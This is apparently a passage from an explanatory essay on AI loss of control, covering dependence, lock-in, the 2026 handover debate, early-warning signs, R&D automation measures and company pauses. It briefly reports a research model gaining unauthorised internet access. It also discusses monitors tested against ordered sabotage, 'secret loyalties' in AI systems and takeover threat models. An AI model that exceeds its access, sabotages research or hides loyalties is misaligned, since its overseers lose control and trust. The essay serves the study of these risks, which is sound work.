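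The story doesn't test this idea well, because a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids would be a catastrophe for a healthy society too. The case for permanence is also thin. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed. Those connections are a reason to expect a crisis to spread quickly, but they also bring in food, money and engineers from places that are still working, and most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

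A place where systems have failed can get help from elsewhere only if other places have not failed in the same way. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* says that humanity has been resilient in the past because its many parts had different weaknesses. If most banks, hospitals and ministries ran on the same two or three AI models, a single flaw could affect them all at once.

Kulveit and colleagues leave open whether their own scenario contains tipping points, but they include a simplified model in which AI steadily takes over tasks and wages rise for years, then collapse before automation is complete. This can happen, for example, if the remaining human tasks become more valuable because they are bottlenecks for the rest of the economy, until too few are left to employ everyone.

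### Why stopping is cheaper than going back

Dependence on AI could show hysteresis, meaning that reversing it would take a bigger change in conditions than the one that caused it. In a hypothetical example, firms replace their staff when AI becomes 10% cheaper than people, but return to human staff only if AI becomes 40% more expensive, because by then the old employees have left, the training courses have closed and managers have rebuilt the work around software.

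| Cost of AI, if human staff cost 100 | Firms that have not yet switched | Firms that have already switched |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | keep people | return to people |
| 120 | keep people | keep AI |
| 95 | keep people | keep AI |
| 85 | switch to AI | keep AI |

When AI costs between 90 and 140, firms' choices depend on their history. If AI costs 90, a government that wants to keep people in these jobs can do so with a 5% tax on AI, which raises the cost to 94.5. If it waits until firms have switched, it needs a tax of about 56%. If the cost of AI has meanwhile fallen to 50, it needs a tax of 180%.

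The 40% would not stay fixed in real life. A year after switching, a firm could rehire its former staff. Twenty years later they would have retired, and if every other firm had switched too, there would be no one to hire from competitors. Some skills may be lost before AI can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that students and employers have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, which makes firms more likely to switch when AI becomes capable.

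### What could make the loss permanent

A 180% tax would be painful, but a determined government could impose it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a stricter test, under which people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. People could meet both conditions while remaining numerous, rich and formally in charge.

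Lost skills are the mildest obstacle to getting influence back. In a 2025 study summarised by HMP Global Learning Network, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. AI may not have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been overworked.

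Losing a skill does not always mean losing power, either. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Lost skills can also be relearned. The US Naval Academy dropped navigation by the stars and began teaching it again in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. A navy can wait several years for new navigators, but recovery is harder for services that cannot pause while people relearn them, such as a city's food supply.

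Concentrated power would be harder to undo. *Here Are The Pathways* lists several ways a small group could use AI to seize a country, including mass surveillance and "secret loyalties", which are hidden objectives that make an AI system favour particular people. Many regimes that looked permanent have fallen. In October 1989 East German security forces let a huge protest in Leipzig go ahead, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies after authoritarian governments had educated their populations. These governments needed soldiers and skilled workers, but a regime with automated forces and an automated economy would need far fewer of either, so the precedents are a weaker guide to whether it would fall.

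Such a regime could still lose to a foreign rival or split from within. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landowners who began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. This suggests that today's owners of AI might lose their position too, but everyone else does not regain power when it passes from one small group to another.

The most durable obstacle to regaining control would be AI systems that preserve a fixed set of goals. Dictatorships can change when the dictator dies, because successors want different things. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could remove this source of change, because people can copy software exactly and repair it from backups. If an institution kept five copies of its goals, each with a 1% chance of damage in any year, it could restore damaged copies every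 year by majority vote. Most of the copies would be damaged in the same year only about once in 100,000 years. With 11 copies, this would happen about once in two billion years. If it were unclear how the goals applied to a new situation, the institution could consult a restored copy of the original AI. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

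They claim that this would be technically feasible, not that it will happen. Somebody would first have to give an AI exactly the goals they intended, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that developers can't yet do this reliably. The institution would also have to be strong enough that no outsider could overthrow it. Majority voting repairs random damage but not a mistake that all the copies share, such as goals that turn out to mean something unintended in a new situation.

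People could lose influence permanently without anyone locking in anything. An AI-run economy might keep changing for thousands of years, shaped by competition between AI systems. Conversely, some lock-in might protect people, for example if AI systems preserved a rule requiring elections.

### A handover by choice

People might also give up control on purpose, and in November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about this. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* recounts that on 25 November Axios reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees associated with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In their view, people will and should safely hand authority to superintelligent AI instead of fighting to keep it.

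Rivals had already objected to the idea, without naming Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that if curing cancer meant losing all control over the future, that was "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Rivals may not be objecting only on principle, since Yeni Şafak reports that they privately worry that such talk could provoke a political backlash.

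Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he held this view. In a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he argued that the case against autocracy applies "word for word" to government by AI, and that people should not trade self-determination for efficiency even if AI made better decisions. He treated tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug separately, and his views on them were mixed. For instance, he was open to limits on AI that builds AI. He also accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic.

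The Straits Times reported this denial alongside two of his earlier remarks. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and in late 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and give people orders. Neither remark flatly contradicts the post, since the first may refer only to handing over tasks and the second is a forecast. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also distinguished forecasting a handover from favouring one. He told Axios that the idea was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that they "don't always think it's good".

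Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear enough for any single decision, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about the combined effect of many decisions. A ministry might automate its forecasts, then its draft laws a few years later, then its replies to citizens, and end up with officials who sign what they can't evaluate. No one in the ministry would have voted to hand over government, and the companies on both sides of the dispute would have sold it the software. The officials' control would depend on whether they could take the work back, which they could test by running the ministry without AI for a week each year, much as hospitals test their backup generators.

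## Warning signs, and limits set in advance

A ministry that ran without AI for a week would be testing how well it recovers from a small disturbance. Ecologists and climate scientists look for approaching thresholds in a similar way, by timing how long a system takes to return to normal after a disturbance. Recovery slows as a system nears some thresholds, which researchers call *critical slowing down*.

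### Slower recovery

Suppose that a warm day leaves a lake with slightly more algae than usual, and that the excess shrinks at a rate κ (kappa). If κ is 1 per day, 37% of the excess remains a day later. If κ is 0.1, 90% remains. Meanwhile the weather keeps pushing the algae up and down at random, with a strength σ. When recovery is slow, each push adds to what remains of the earlier ones, so the algae wander further from their usual level. As long as the pushes are small,

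variance = σ²/2κ

correlation between readings one day apart = e^(−κ)

The variance is the average squared distance from the usual level. When κ falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold and the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Anyone with a long record of daily readings can look for both signs without disturbing the lake.

The correlation behaves like a reproduction number. At 0.90, nine-tenths of a disturbance remains at the next reading, and at 1 disturbances would no longer fade.

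In the equation for the fold, dx/dt = a + x − x³, the recovery rate in the lower state is 3x² − 1. It reaches zero at the threshold, where a is 0.385:

| a | Share of the way to the threshold | Recovery rate | Variance, compared with a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.00 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 78% | 0.86 | 2.3 times |
| 0.38 | 99% | 0.19 | 10.5 times |

The variance only slightly more than doubles over the first 78% of the way, then rises more than fourfold over the next 21%, so much of the warning comes late.

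Slow recovery is also of little use for predicting what happens beyond the threshold. As they approach their critical values, the ruler that bows gradually and the similar system that jumps recover at exactly the same rate. Kuehn lists another sign, fluctuations that become lopsided, but the standard signs all depend on the assumption that random disturbances are small.

### A lake and an ocean current

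Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested these signs on a whole lake in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). Small fish that eat zooplankton dominated the lake. Over three years the researchers gradually added largemouth bass, which eat the small fish, until the food web reorganised around the bass. They monitored an unaltered neighbouring lake for comparison. The warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the change was complete.

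The team knew a change was coming because they were causing it. *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* (2017), by Michael Pace, Carpenter and others, describes a later experiment that came closer to what a policymaker would want. The researchers fertilised a lake until the warning signs passed limits they had set beforehand, then stopped. The algae soon fell back to about the level of an unfertilised lake. A large bloom developed in another lake that they kept fertilising.

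The best-known attempt to forecast a threshold this way concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen published *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* in 2023. Continuous measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so they used sea-surface temperatures in the northern Atlantic since 1870 as a stand-in. Variance and correlation had both risen in this record. They fitted an equation with a fold to it and estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095.

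Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues replied in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (2024). When they varied the temperature records and the assumptions, the same approach gave tipping dates from 2050 to 8065. Nineteenth-century ships measured sea temperatures only in scattered places, and the way researchers fill the gaps can change the variance and the correlation. The Ditlevsens' range covered the uncertainty in fitting their equation, but not the possibility that the equation or the stand-in was wrong.

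Later work has relied more on physics. René van Westen and colleagues (2024) made the circulation collapse in a detailed climate model and found a physical warning sign, the amount of fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. They concluded that the real circulation was moving towards tipping, but gave no date. Jonathan Baker and colleagues (2025) ran 34 climate models under extreme conditions. The circulation weakened in all of them, but winds over the Southern Ocean kept some of it going. Scientists still disagree about whether a full collapse is likely this century, even with 150 years of data and well-understood equations for moving water.

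### False alarms and missing ones

If swings in the weather become just over three times as large, the variance of a lake's algae rises tenfold even though the lake recovers as fast as ever. The correlation between successive measurements would stay at 0.37, which is why researchers check it as well as the variance. But the correlation can also rise when the lake is no closer to a threshold, for instance if warm spells start to last longer.

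Studying past collapses can make the warning signs look more reliable than they are. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings, in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), simulated systems whose conditions never deteriorated and picked out those that collapsed by chance. Many of these showed the warning signs beforehand, because a run of chance shocks in the same direction looks much like slow recovery.

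False alarms can also outnumber true ones when few systems are close to a threshold. Suppose 50 of 1,000 lakes are close to tipping, and a test detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. The test would raise 40 true alarms and 95 false ones.

These signs give no warning of a large shock, and they warn of fast change only in some cases. In the equation for rate-induced tipping, with μ at 1, the recovery rate is 2√(1 − r), where r is the speed at which conditions change. If r rises slowly from 0.75 to 0.99, the recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.2, and an observer might notice. But if r jumps from 0 to 1.01, the system starts to tip with no earlier fall in the recovery rate.

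### What to measure in AI research

AI progress is growth driven by people, chips and money. It has no usual level to return to, so nobody can time its recovery the way ecologists time a lake's.

Burtsev's model has an equivalent. A one-off improvement puts a company ahead of where it would otherwise have been. This lead fades if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1, but near 1 the difference is hard to see. With the starting values in the model's scenarios, leads at R values of 0.95 and 1.05 would differ by less than 2% after two years. Faster research would make the difference visible sooner, but measuring it would still require knowing what the company would have achieved without the improvement, and there is no equivalent of an untouched neighbouring lake to compare it with.

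Researchers therefore propose measuring the loop itself. Ord's candidate is the generation time. For Burtsev, the most informative sign is whether each gain in AI's research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures, which include:

- how much of its research budget a company spends on computing
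- how researchers divide their time, and how much faster they think AI makes them
- how much less computing a given test score requires each year
- which actions AI systems may take without a person's approval.

Some of the other measures concern control more than speed. The paper defines an *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. A company could test its monitors by ordering an AI to sabotage experiments in a copy of the company's research environment, then counting how often the monitors caught it. This test would not show whether an AI would attempt sabotage without being ordered to.

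Each measure can mislead by itself. Computing's share of the budget might rise because AI is replacing staff, or because chips have become more expensive. Test scores can show that full automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is. The paper recommends reading the measures together. If AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while people were finding more defects in its work, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

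The companies hold most of the data. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting of how much research companies have automated, how much computing goes to AI-directed experiments, or how many improvements began as an AI's idea.

Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, but no theory gives the share at which such automation becomes dangerous. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what value of its own measures would lead it to limit its research.

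### Limits that companies set for themselves

Companies have set broader limits. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the developers whose safety policies covered AI that improves AI. Google DeepMind described the danger mainly as someone misusing a model that speeds up AI progress to obtain other powerful models unsafely.

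Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that the company disclosed, in a filing for its planned sale of shares in autumn 2026, that it "may imminently meet" this definition. A few days later, METR published its finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. In a comment quoted by thezvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra said she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. ETV Bharat reported that Sam McCandlish had promised a report on where the company stood.

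So a company and an outside expert could disagree about whether a threshold had been crossed when it mattered, because "dramatically" doesn't specify an amount. A numerical threshold would be clearer, but one researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought that the more concrete a red line was, the less it had to do with the danger people feared. For example, a rule against letting AI write more than half of a company's code would have been easy to enforce, but Claude passed that level at Anthropic without an intelligence explosion.

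The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, notes in *IST launches RSI initiative* that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. With an initial grant of $875,000, it wants to work with developers and governments on usable thresholds and on the steps that should follow when a system crosses one. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, starts by asking how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development.

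Bodkin and colleagues propose a limit that doesn't require locating a threshold for acceleration. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help, much as a student defends a thesis. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could. After repeated failures, their unit would lose the right to release anything. The team would have to understand the design and the code thoroughly, but would not have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can.

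The audits respond to a real change in how some researchers work. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". But the audits would protect people's understanding of the research without setting a limit on its pace. A team could pass every audit while its company's R rose from 0.9 to 1.2. The audits would slow research mainly by making people take the time to understand it, and companies that skipped them would gain an advantage.

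### Inspectors and speed limits

Rules for every company would remove that advantage. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) proposes several. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Under the proposals, companies would report standard measures of automation to governments and auditors. Independent inspectors might work inside the companies, as inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission do at power plants. Governments might limit how far AI capabilities could rise within a given period, and prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres.

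The group wants all this in place beforehand because there might be little time afterwards. It averages Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research, which gives λ − β of 0.39, and assumes that AI has taken over all AI research and that nothing else holds it back. If software efficiency first takes 4.5 months to double, each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. The pace of progress would double after nine or ten months and reach ten times its initial level less than eight months later, about 17 months from the start. A government that waited for the pace to double and then took two years to pass a law would pass it more than a year after the tenfold rise.

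Those figures are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% range for λ/β includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down instead. The paper also describes defining an intelligence explosion precisely as "tricky" and leaves that for future work. A speed limit is hard to define too, because it needs an agreed measure of capability. If the limit were 15 points a year on the Epoch index, a company could comply while its models improved much faster at something the index does not test.

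Inspectors are easier to justify, since they would be useful whether or not an explosion was coming, and Anthropic has already committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Powers to stop research are riskier because, as the September paper warns, a government could use badly designed ones to slow every company except its favourite.

Pachocki has also suggested that companies' voluntary policies may have to become mandatory standards, and that developers should coordinate slowdowns when they need time to build confidence in their safety measures, according to Kumari (2026) in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*.

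### The pauses of autumn 2026

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now trains such models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

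The arrangement resembles the one Fermi's team used. But 35 seconds is a small part of the response time when development cycles last months. An emergency stop cannot help until somebody decides to use it, and OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare breach only after 54 days.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The pause did not follow an incident. Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which directly lengthens the generation time.

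The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Each day of delay would therefore postpone them by one to two hours. A small effect is unsurprising, because Anthropic continued its smaller experiments and its rivals continued their work.

Burtsev's idea of shared improvements suggests another reason why one company's pause may do little. If ten companies reached an R of 1.1 only by sharing improvements and one paused, the other nine would still have an R of about 1.07. If only two companies shared improvements to the same total extent, a pause by either would lower the other's R to 0.8.

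The delay may still be worthwhile if six weeks of security work makes a later accident less likely, a benefit that the estimate of two to three days does not measure. The delay also gave Anthropic some practice in stopping while doing so was voluntary.

### How wide a margin

Nobody currently knows how close AI research is to sustaining its own acceleration, and a loss of control would be even harder to predict.

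One response is to stop well short of the estimated threshold, which sacrifices some progress, though less if the estimate is more precise. Suppose the best estimate of a threshold is 100 on some scale, with a standard error of 20. Keeping the chance of crossing it to 2.5% means stopping at about 61. If better measurements halved the error, developers could go on to about 80 at the same risk.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board who speaks here for himself, argues for a wide margin in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to do so later, when it matters. He would put the chance of an AI takeover at around one in two if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

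Stopping early also does harm. If AI would have produced a medicine that saves 100,000 lives a year, a year's delay means 100,000 deaths it would have prevented. A post on Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI but gives personal views, supports laws that keep people in control of AI companies. But it warns that fear of self-improvement could lead to bans on useful work in fields such as biomedicine, and to treating every use of AI in AI research as dangerous, although researchers have long used AI this way.

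In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan favor preparing to slow AI self-improvement, but not slowing it yet. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to help develop the tools for pacing. Fist and Khan take the letter's concerns seriously but are not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harm, especially if governments did it badly. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that governments first specify when automated research would pose severe risks. If companies crossed that threshold, governments would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer, or into spreading the benefits of existing AI.

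This plan gives up less progress than slowing down at once, but it depends on recognising the threshold in time. Pace's team could wait to stop fertilising until its readings passed the limit because the lake could still recover. Waiting for clearer signs would also be reasonable with AI if a mistake could be corrected, and a wide margin would then waste a good deal of progress. But even a fairly small chance of a permanent mistake would justify stopping early. The right margin therefore depends at least as much on whether people could recover from crossing the threshold as on how near it is.
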